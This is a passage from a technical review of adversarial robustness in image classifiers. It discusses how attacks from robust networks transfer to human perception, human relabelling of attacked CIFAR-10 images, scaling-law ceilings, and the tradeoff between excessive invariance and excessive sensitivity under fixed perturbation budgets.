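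Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, altered one photograph until a network's internal response to it matched its response to a different photograph. With standard networks, the altered image still looked like the original photograph. With networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, it contained recognisable parts of the second photograph, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

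In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found something similar in models that predict human brain scans from a network's features. They altered pictures to raise or lower the predicted response of a brain region that responds to faces. Attacks on standard models looked like noise, while attacks on robust models made the pictures look more or less like faces. They did not test how people respond to these pictures. They also allowed larger changes for the robust models, and larger changes are easier to see. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing guide models under the same limit on the size of the changes.

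Training the guide against larger changes doesn't always make its attacks work better on people. People were most sensitive to attacks from the guide trained at 3, somewhat less sensitive to those from the guide trained at 10, and much less sensitive to those from the guide trained at 1. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports a similar pattern when the target is a standard network, with attacks from slightly robust networks transferring better than those from either standard or more robust networks. One possible reason is that a network trained against large changes has to ignore everything such changes can erase, including some details that other observers use.

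### The twofold gap between people and robust networks

People still did better than the second robust network that Gaziv and colleagues used for comparison, which differed from the guide only in its random starting point. It typically took about twice the perturbation to disrupt people at the same rate as this network.

The second network may have done worse than people only because it resembles the guide, so the result does not establish that people are twice as robust. Considerable evidence supports this explanation. Gaziv and colleagues observed that attacks made with a robust guide carried over to their second network more fully than attacks made with a standard guide. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that ResNet networks trained in the same way tend to ignore the same changes to an image, and that adversarial training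 increased this overlap even between different designs.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how well attacks carried over between 69 ImageNet networks. Of the 13 design features they examined, the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The guide and the second network share all of these features, and a person presumably shares few of them.

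Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained robust versions of 36 networks, computed attacks on a few small ones, and tried those attacks on larger ones, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack.

| Attack computed on | Accuracy of robust networks | Accuracy of standard networks |
|---|---|---|
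| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust networks usually start with lower clean accuracy, so accuracies can be compared fairly within each column but not directly between the two. Switching from a standard to a robust source lowered the robust networks' accuracy by 35 percentage points and the standard networks' by only 6. When the source and target were both robust and convolutional, as they are in Gaziv and colleagues' comparison, accuracy fell to 9.0%. These pairs were different networks of different sizes.

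The objection to the twofold gap still holds, despite some evidence against it. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agree with each other less on ordinary photographs as their robustness increases, so two of them are far from interchangeable. But agreement rose with robustness on images altered to carry the features that one network uses, and attacked images are more like these than like ordinary photographs.

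The gap also depends on the guide. Gaziv and colleagues calculated how large a steering attack had to be before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. The required size was 9 with the guide trained at 3 and 196 with the guide trained at 1. The second figure is more than the typical distance between two photographs. With the standard guide, no attack in the range they tested was large enough. Human vision was the same in each case, so the larger figures reflect the weakness of the guide. There is no reason to think the guide trained at 3 is the best possible, and Gaziv and colleagues call their estimates of human sensitivity lower bounds.

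The twofold gap is therefore compatible with people being more robust than these networks, equally robust or less robust. Suppose that half of the answers changed at a length of 7 for the second network and 14 for people (invented numbers). An attack computed for people might need a length of 14, 10 or only 5 to change half of their answers.

A better comparison would test robust networks of very different designs on the same pictures. If those networks also needed about twice the perturbation, similarity to the guide would explain the gap. If they failed as early as the second network did, the case for a real human advantage would be stronger. This test would need no new participants, because Gaziv and colleagues have published the altered images and people's answers.

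### Later work on steering people

The same method can make people more accurate. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (*L-WISE*, 2024) used a robust network to push photographs towards their correct category. They showed 62 people pictures of 16 kinds of animal, each for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those altered with a perturbation budget of 20. Three ordinary methods of enhancing contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more. This is good evidence that the network learned features that people use, because a change that only damaged the picture could not have raised their scores.

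Talbot and colleagues then used altered pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories, starting with strong enhancement and easy examples, then gradually reducing the enhancement and adding harder examples. On ordinary photographs of four kinds of moth, people taught this way scored 60%, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. On four kinds of skin lesion, they scored 47% and the control group scored 38%. Some of the benefit came from the choice of easy examples, but people taught with enhancement alone still scored 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions.

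These experiments treat people as interchangeable, and an attack that works on the average person may miss differences between individuals. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* describes an attempt to target individuals. In the laboratory, 18 people each labelled about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to fit each person's answers. They then made new digits meant to make two people disagree, so that one would see, say, a 3 and the other a 7.

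When the two people split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than with the first set of pictures. The share of pictures that split them rose by only about 3%. The effect is modest, and the pictures were chosen for their ambiguity, but this is the closest anyone has come to computing an attack for a particular person. The researchers kept the changes meaningful with an image generator rather than adversarial training, so robust networks aren't the only way to make images that sway people.

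Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) found that their model generally overestimated how much its images would shift the activity of neurons in monkeys (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

Successful steering also does not show that people and robust networks divide up images in the same way. An attack can push a picture well into the region that both would call "cat" even if they disagree about where that region begins. For the 17 networks that they had not used to make their pictures, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's accuracy under attack and how often it matched people's choices. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link could still exist. All 17 were also among the most robust available, so their robustness varied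 little. Adversarial training clearly brings a network's attacks closer to what people respond to, but there is no evidence yet that further gains on the robustness leaderboards will do the same.

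## People relabelling the images of a robustness benchmark

On a robustness benchmark, a network's answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the photograph's original label. If an attack on a robust network can make a horse look like a dog, some of those answers are not really errors, because a person would also say "dog". Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. They had set out to learn why the best networks still classified only about 71% of the attacked images correctly on such a simple dataset.

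### A predicted ceiling near 90%

One possible answer was that nobody had trained a big enough network on enough pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks in more than 200 combinations of network and training set, then fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated as many as 100 million artificial ones with each of their better image generators. They graded the generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, where zero is a perfect match.

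For perfect artificial images, the fitted formula is:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the training set grow. Making the network ten times larger reduces the first term by only about 42%. The 0.48 never shrinks, and imperfect images multiply it by (1 + FID)^0.16, which raises it to 0.56 for the best generator.

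To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, the predicted plateau for an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many perfect images.

The 90% figure is less certain than it looks. With the best generator they had, the same line gives a ceiling of about 84%. A second formula, fitted to all their generators at once, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of about 87%. The accuracies also come from a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. Finally, the calculation is an extrapolation, because the best accuracy anyone had reached was about 74%, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.69.

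There is better evidence that accuracy rises slowly towards the ceiling than there is for the ceiling's exact value. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their best network took a little over 10^21. By their formula, 10^25 operations would give about 80% accuracy with artificial images of roughly the quality they had, and 86% with perfect ones. These estimates assume that nobody finds a better training method or network design.

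According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large a network trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose a better balance, and with a larger computing budget they trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million samples. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

### Relabelling the network's failures

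The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a score of 73.71% means the network classified 7,371 correctly under attack and misclassified 2,629. It had misclassified about 630 of those 2,629 even before the attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 on a web page, working at their own pace. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the original photographs. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled only the attacked versions.

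Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, but nobody labelled 10,000 attacked images. They assumed that people would have got all 7,371 of the network's successes right and added the average number of its failures that people got right:

7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046 out of 10,000

People correctly labelled 1,675 of the 2,629 images they saw, or about 64%. GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160, or 44%, which becomes 85.31% under the same assumption.

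The original photographs serve as a control. People scored 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the originals right, and the attack caused about 660 errors, or 6.6 points on the full benchmark. The other 3 points of error would come from pictures that people found hard even without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute all of the roughly 10% error to the attack, which seems too much.

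The control isn't perfect either. The instructions on the web page suggest that each original appeared right after its attacked version. If so, the labellers were repeatedly shown how the attack tends to mislead, and they may have become better than newcomers at labelling attacked images correctly.

### Invalid images

An invalid adversarial image is an attacked image that no longer clearly shows the object named by its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues needed a rule for identifying these, because a labeller who can't recognise the object will sometimes guess correctly. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers (GPT-4 included) named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

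The invalid images were of two kinds. Deceptive images were those for which most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, such as a cat that became a bird or a horse that became a dog. Ambiguous images showed no clear object. Deceptive images made up 39% of the invalid ones, or about 280 pictures.

The deceptive images are the study's most convincing evidence. If all three people had picked their wrong answers at random, at least two would have matched the network's wrong answer only about 3% of the time. Some of the agreement must come from pairs such as cats and dogs, which are easy to confuse in any tiny photograph. But the team compared examples with the originals and found new features of birds, deer and dogs.

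The figure of 727 is only approximate. If an attacked picture could equally well be a cat or a dog and all four labellers guess at random, at least two of them will be right 69% of the time, so the picture would usually count as valid. The rule also doesn't account for how well people labelled the originals, so a photograph that was unrecognisable from the start would count as invalid even though the attack hadn't made it unrecognisable.

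Bartoldson and colleagues then removed the 727 images and rescored everyone on the remaining 9,273.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Both scores rise by about 6 points, so removing the invalid images barely changes the gap between the network and people. The human score was bound to rise, because the rule removes images that people mostly got wrong. The study changes the standard of comparison from an assumed human score of 100% to people's measured accuracy on the attacked images, which puts the network about 17 points behind instead of 26.

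Removing invalid images would also be hard to do routinely. AutoAttack computes new changes for every network it tests, so the invalid images differ from one network to the next. Each new entry on a leaderboard would need its own panel of people to check the images.

### Why 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy

The 2,629 images are the ones the network got wrong, so it scores zero on them by construction, and any correct answer from a person puts people ahead. The labellers faced only a transferred attack, so their score can't show that people are more robust than the network, and it doesn't show a network outperforming people either.

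The assumption that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly matters less. AutoAttack failed to fool the network on those images, but some of the changes it tried might have confused a person. If people misclassified 5% of them, their overall score would fall from 90.46% to about 86.8%. To fall to the network's level, they would have to misclassify 23%, which seems very unlikely because the network got these images right and is much worse than people at recognizing images.

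The three-person panel is a bigger worry. With 2,629 pictures, luck in the choice of images moves the overall human score by only about half a point either way. But three people are too few to show how much the public varies, and these three belonged to the team whose scaling law predicted a ceiling. They knew the pictures had been altered, and they had to rate their own confidence in each answer, which affected which images counted as valid. Outside labellers should make judgements this subjective. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and put some of the images in a public online quiz so others could add to the estimate.

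They also point out that the human score of 90.46% is close to the scaling law's ceiling of 90%, and treat each as support for the other. The match is weak evidence because the ceiling describes a hypothetical network facing attacks built for that network, while the human score describes people facing attacks built for a different system that is right 74% of the time. The other versions of the ceiling, 84% and 87%, are also much further from the human score. A ceiling below 100% is still reasonable to expect, since a network that classified images exactly as people do would also get the deceptive ones "wrong".

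The problem may also be worse on CIFAR-10 than on benchmarks with larger images. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that an animal's ear can be two or three pixels wide, and there is little other detail to reveal a false one. Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw in much larger photographs, but they allowed far larger changes to the images than the ImageNet benchmark does. Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs more study.

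The same thing can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse after the ten-step attack they used to train their networks, and it looks like something between a horse and a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse. More generally, a fixed budget can allow an attack to change what an image actually shows, as the next section discusses.

Invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 points that the network lost. The other 19 points come from images that at least one or two labellers could still read, so these still count as failures. Salvatore and colleagues offer one explanation for them. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs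 of a class varied in only 10 to 20. If the images that a network calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the images for more robust networks tended to vary in fewer directions, but even for the best network they varied in far more than real photographs do.

### Whether people notice the changes

Benchmark limits are supposed to keep the changes to an image too small to matter to people, and researchers often call such changes imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person saw 50 pictures of birds, 224 pixels on a side, and said whether each had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and as four attacked copies, with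 limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted changes of 4/255 more than half the time, and changes of 8/255 over 80% of the time. So changes at the ImageNet benchmark's limit of 4/255 are visible to many people who are looking for them.

The test made detection fairly easy. People had seen examples of altered pictures beforehand, they knew what to look for, and they saw each bird five times. Four-fifths of the pictures were altered, so people could score well by answering "altered" by default, but that can't explain why they caught the large changes and missed the small ones. The results don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10, where the pictures are much smaller.

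Someone can notice a change to an image without being fooled by it, for example by seeing a strange texture on a bird and still calling it a bird. They might also look at one of Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images and be fooled into seeing a dog, without noticing anything odd.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbation budgets deserve more attention. On the same bird dataset, their standard network's accuracy fell from 73.7% on clean images to 0.15% at 1/255, a change that people hardly ever noticed. With ordinary adversarial training, the same architecture scored 27.8% at 1/255, but its clean accuracy was only 34.6%. Errors at 1/255 are clearer failures than any at 8/255, because it is implausible that the image no longer shows the right bird.

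### The best scores as of 2026

Besides AutoAttack scores, RobustBench accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. Bunzel gives these top scores in July 2026.

| Benchmark | Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
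| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies networks that are already robust instead of training new ones. It inserts an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. This removes much of the effect of an attack and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the record from 73.71%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues' network, to 75.28%.

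A different network design has reached almost the same level. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of self-attention network. Their large version scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000. Bartoldson and colleagues would count 10,000 passes as about 500 million images, the same number they used to train their own network. The change of design therefore added about one point to the score, less than the nearly three points gained by training five times as long.

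Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has climbed slowly, as predicted, but nobody has tested whether it will plateau near 90%. The best network is still almost 15 points below that level, and a ceiling of 84% would fit the results so far just as well. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there is little recent evidence to settle the question. A network that scored well above 90% under strong attacks would refute the prediction.

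Researchers have achieved higher robustness on ImageNet than the leaderboard shows. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, about 9 points above the top entry in Bunzel's list. They trained a network of a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period of training on full-sized pictures with a three-step attack.

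Their result beat the previous record by 11.4 points, a much larger jump than any recent one on CIFAR-10. Greater scale may therefore help more on large, varied photographs than the CIFAR-10 formula suggests. How much of the remaining 29% models could still gain depends partly on how many of the attacked ImageNet pictures still show what their labels name. Bartoldson and colleagues' panel looked only at CIFAR-10, so it did not measure this.

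## When resisting a change is itself the mistake

A robustness benchmark gives a network credit for keeping its answer when an attacker alters the image, even if the altered image now shows a different object, making the original answer wrong.

Networks do make this mistake. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), built a network that can run backwards, from its internal signals to a picture. They combined photograph A's label-determining signals with all of photograph B's other signals. Running the network backwards on this combination produced a picture that looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all thousand ImageNet classes. An ordinary network failed in much the same way under a gradient attack.

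### Two opposite failures

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and let O(x) be the label people would give it, which can be "none of these" if they can't name the object. Let x* be an altered version of x within the budget ε, and suppose the network labelled x correctly.

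- **Excessive sensitivity:** the network's label changes although people's does not. In symbols, f(x*) ≠ f(x) while O(x*) = O(x).
- **Excessive invariance:** the network's label stays the same although people now name a different object. In symbols, f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x).

Robust accuracy tests only for sensitivity. It assumes that people would give every image within the budget the original label.

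A network that labels every picture "cat" has no excessive sensitivity, but its excessive invariance is as high as possible. Its poor accuracy on clean images would reveal the problem. But a network can be accurate on clean images and still fail to respond to changes that matter to people.

### Why one budget cannot prevent both

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would call something else. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), some image within the budget has a different right answer, so a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the budget must be wrong about x or that image. To agree with people about both, a classifier must change its answer, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

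Suppose x is a photograph of a frog. At distance 5 there is an altered version that people call a deer, and at distance 8 there is a speckled version that they still call a frog (invented numbers). Here is what happens to a network that never changes its answer within the budget:

| Budget | Deer-like image at distance 5 | Speckled frog at distance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free to answer "deer" | No protection |
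| 6 | Must answer "frog", which is wrong | No protection |
| 9 | Must answer "frog", which is wrong | Must answer "frog", which is right |

Any budget that protects the speckled frog also forces a mistake on the deer. Over a test set, the robust accuracy of a classifier that always agrees with people cannot exceed the share of images for which ε*(x) is larger than ε.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. An ℓ2 change of length 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry, while another change, of length 24.3, is nearly imperceptible. Any ℓ2 budget large enough to include the imperceptible change therefore also includes the removal of the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that this case is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects.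 Tramèr and colleagues add two more examples, in which a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple and a change of length 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry.

This happens because the ℓ2 norm doesn't depend on where the changes are. A change with a norm of 24 can faintly alter the whole picture or repaint about 3% of it.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. By "perfect" they mean that any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. With such a measure, you could label any new picture by finding the nearest of a set of examples, one from each class. A benchmark needs only a zone around each photograph in which the label stays the same, so the proof doesn't rule out a measure that is good enough for that purpose. The usual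 measures are not very good. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives matched people's judgements of small changes.

### Digits that change for people but not for networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. It was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 or even 0.4, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.03 on the same scale.

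Their attack is designed to change people's answers and uses no information about the network under test. It starts from a digit, such as an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moves every pixel towards the match as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Another version changes as few pixels as possible. It groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters, tries changing different combinations of clusters, and uses an image generator to pick the result that looks most like the new digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

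Forty people labelled the results, mixed in with ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Change allowed | People's label changed (automated attack) | People's label changed (edited by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 of the 784 pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues' counts of changed, unchanged and undecided images add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The 2019 version of the study gives 48 changed images, which would make the total 100.

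Tramèr and colleagues then tested the networks on only the images that had changed people's labels and counted how often each network gave the new label.

| Network | Few pixels | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (turns every pixel black or white) | 47% | 0% | 8% |

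Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, though the ℓ∞ 0.3 column covers only 21 images. The size of the gap depends on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 version, the undefended network matched people's label on 54% of the few-pixel images and on none of the ℓ∞ images, so it did no better than some of the defended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a more controlled test, in which they trained networks of a single design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

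These results limit how high a network should score. One researcher, editing 50 digits by hand with a budget of 0.4, changed people's labels for 88% of them, so a classifier that agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most about 12% on the 50 digits. A more skilful editor might lower that limit. Yet the network trained at 0.4 scored 90% under a PGD attack with the same budget. At 0.3 the limit is about 74%, and the network trained at 0.3 scored 92%. The sample is small, but not small enough to explain gaps of this size. Many of the digits counted as correct must be ones on which the networks also fail to respond to changes that people notice.

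Mathematical guarantees don't help, because they use the same budget. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network, which had a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could cause a misclassification. On the automated images for that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time and people's label 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it gave people's label 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would match people's labels equally often, because people kept the original label on 63% and 12% of the images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label even when people would change it.

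If an experimenter scored the hand-edited digits by their original labels, people would get about 12% and the certified network 87% or more. The network would appear far more robust than people, but almost all of its lead would come from digits it misclassified.

MNIST makes this kind of robustness easy to learn. Nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so a network can round each one without losing accuracy on clean digits. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper shows a "1" and a "4" that look quite different to people but become identical after rounding. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that were rotated and shifted as well as attacked. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

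### When a human answer counts as an error

Whether people are wrong to call an altered image of a frog a deer depends on the standard used to judge them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the image the same label before and after. For photographs, the reference is human vision. They show that accuracy and robustness then no longer conflict, since a classifier that matches people has both. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) similarly points out that a classifier that is right about every possible image has no adversarial risk when judged by the true labels of the altered images, but can look fragile when judged by the original labels.

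Using human judgment as the correct answer works for testing networks, but it makes people right by definition, so no image could ever count as fooling them. Testing a person requires a standard other than that person's own answer. A sensible one is the answer most other people give when they have plenty of time to look.

By that standard, someone in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment who mistook a briefly flashed image of a cat for a dog made an error if people with more time would see a cat.

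Gaziv and colleagues' pictures are harder to judge. Their budget of 30 is larger than the change that turned the tennis ball into a strawberry, and people saw the pictures for at most 800 milliseconds. If people with unlimited time also saw a cat in the altered photograph of a dog, "cat" would be the right answer, and a network that still answered "dog" would be wrong. The 90% disruption rate therefore shows that the attack changed what people saw, but it isn't necessarily a human error rate.

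### Whether smaller budgets solve the problem

Excessive invariance within the budget is only possible when the budget is larger than ε*(x), so researchers could avoid it by choosing smaller budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the usual budgets are already small enough. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the closest class is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r.

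The proof is sound, but these distances don't show that a budget is safe. They are measured between photographs in the collection, while ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently, whether or not anyone has photographed it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that the separation guarantee applies only to the region around the data.

In MNIST, Yang and colleagues found a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.737 between images of different digits, so by their theorem a classifier should be able to achieve perfect accuracy and robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. But Tramèr and colleagues, staying within that limit, changed the labels people gave to 21% to 26% of the digits. The ℓ∞ norm also tends to exaggerate how far apart two photographs are, because one very different pixel can make the distance large.

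For natural images, resisting a change becomes a mistake when the change is large enough to make people relabel the picture. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats CIFAR-10 changes of 8/255 as safe, 16/255 as sometimes changing the label and 32/255 as often changing it. It includes a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 at 25/255 in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018).

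When Addepalli and colleagues raised the budget for ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to the contradictory labels, but larger changes are also harder to resist when the labels are right.

Even 8/255 isn't entirely safe, as the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images show. Those images can't be used to measure excessive invariance, because Bartoldson and colleagues' panel labelled only images on which the network had failed. Any excessive invariance would be among the 7,371 images on which the network kept its answer, which nobody labelled. AutoAttack also doesn't look for changes that people would notice and the network would ignore. Still, the best score is only about 75%, so excessive sensitivity remains the larger known problem on CIFAR-10.

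The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is safer still. It rules out the tennis ball example, because removing the ball changes some pixels by far more than 4/255. But it also excludes most of the larger changes that people ignore.

Training a network to resist small changes may also affect how it responds to larger ones. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues started from an ImageNet photograph, such as a goose, and moved it step by step towards another, such as a terrier. At each step they avoided directions that would lower the network's confidence in "goose". The final pictures looked like the terrier, but the network still confidently labelled them a goose. This worked on both standard networks and networks trained to resist changes of up to 4/255.

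They then averaged the network's confidence in the original label over many blends of the starting photograph and two of these end pictures. For the ResNet-50 design, the average was 0.56 with standard training and 0.83 with adversarial training. They take this as evidence that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. That conclusion is doubtful because a blend that is partly goose may be correctly labeled "goose", and they didn't ask people to label the blends. The end pictures for the robust network also kept more traces of the starting photograph. For a vision transformer, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59.

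Recent work tries to replace the single fixed budget. *Robust Alignment* (2026) trains with smaller changes to images near the network's decision boundary. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) stretches the allowed region in the directions in which similar images vary, so the region might include versions of an X-ray with a slightly larger or smaller lesion. The first method adapts to the network and the second to the data, but neither guarantees that people would give every image in the allowed region the same label.

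### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network, they estimate that this set nearly fills the space of possible images, and they attribute adversarial images to its size. Most images in the set look like noise to people, so they don't count as excessive invariance under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires that people can name a different object in the image.

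To estimate the size of the set, they generated up to a million of its members from random noise and measured how the results varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one independent direction. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples is enormous.

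For the human side, they applied the same measures to photographs of each class. The CIFAR-10 photographs had a dimension of about 10 by the participation ratio and just over 20 by the neighbour method, compared with about 250 and 150 for the most robust networks. The link between higher robust accuracy and lower dimension also held for ImageNet networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for deer, dog and horse were between 80 and 140, and some samples looked like those animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the lowest participation ratio for any class was 1,397, and the samples looked like noise.

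The comparison with people makes the large assumption that a collection of photographs represents everything they recognise. People also recognise drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with faint noise in any of the 3,072 values. The human set for "cat", defined the same way as for networks, therefore also extends at least a little way in every direction. The participation ratio gives little weight to these small variations, so a large gap between people and networks might remain, but measuring it would require asking people about many kinds of image.

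The sampling method is a bigger problem. The search stops as soon as the network's confidence is high enough, which takes only a small change with a standard network, so the samples are still mostly the noise they started from. At CIFAR-10's size, a million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the standard network. At ImageNet's size, noise would give about 131,000, and they report just over 130,000. So the measured dimension for standard networks is almost exactly that of the starting points. This result confirms that a small change to almost any noise image can produce any label, but that is the fragility they set out to explain. The link between dimension and robustness is partly built into the method, because robust networks require larger changes, which move the samples further from the noise.

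Their geometric model doesn't close the gap either. It treats the set of "cat" images as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. As the ellipsoid expands from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. The typical distance is then about 7, but an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can move the image only 1.7.

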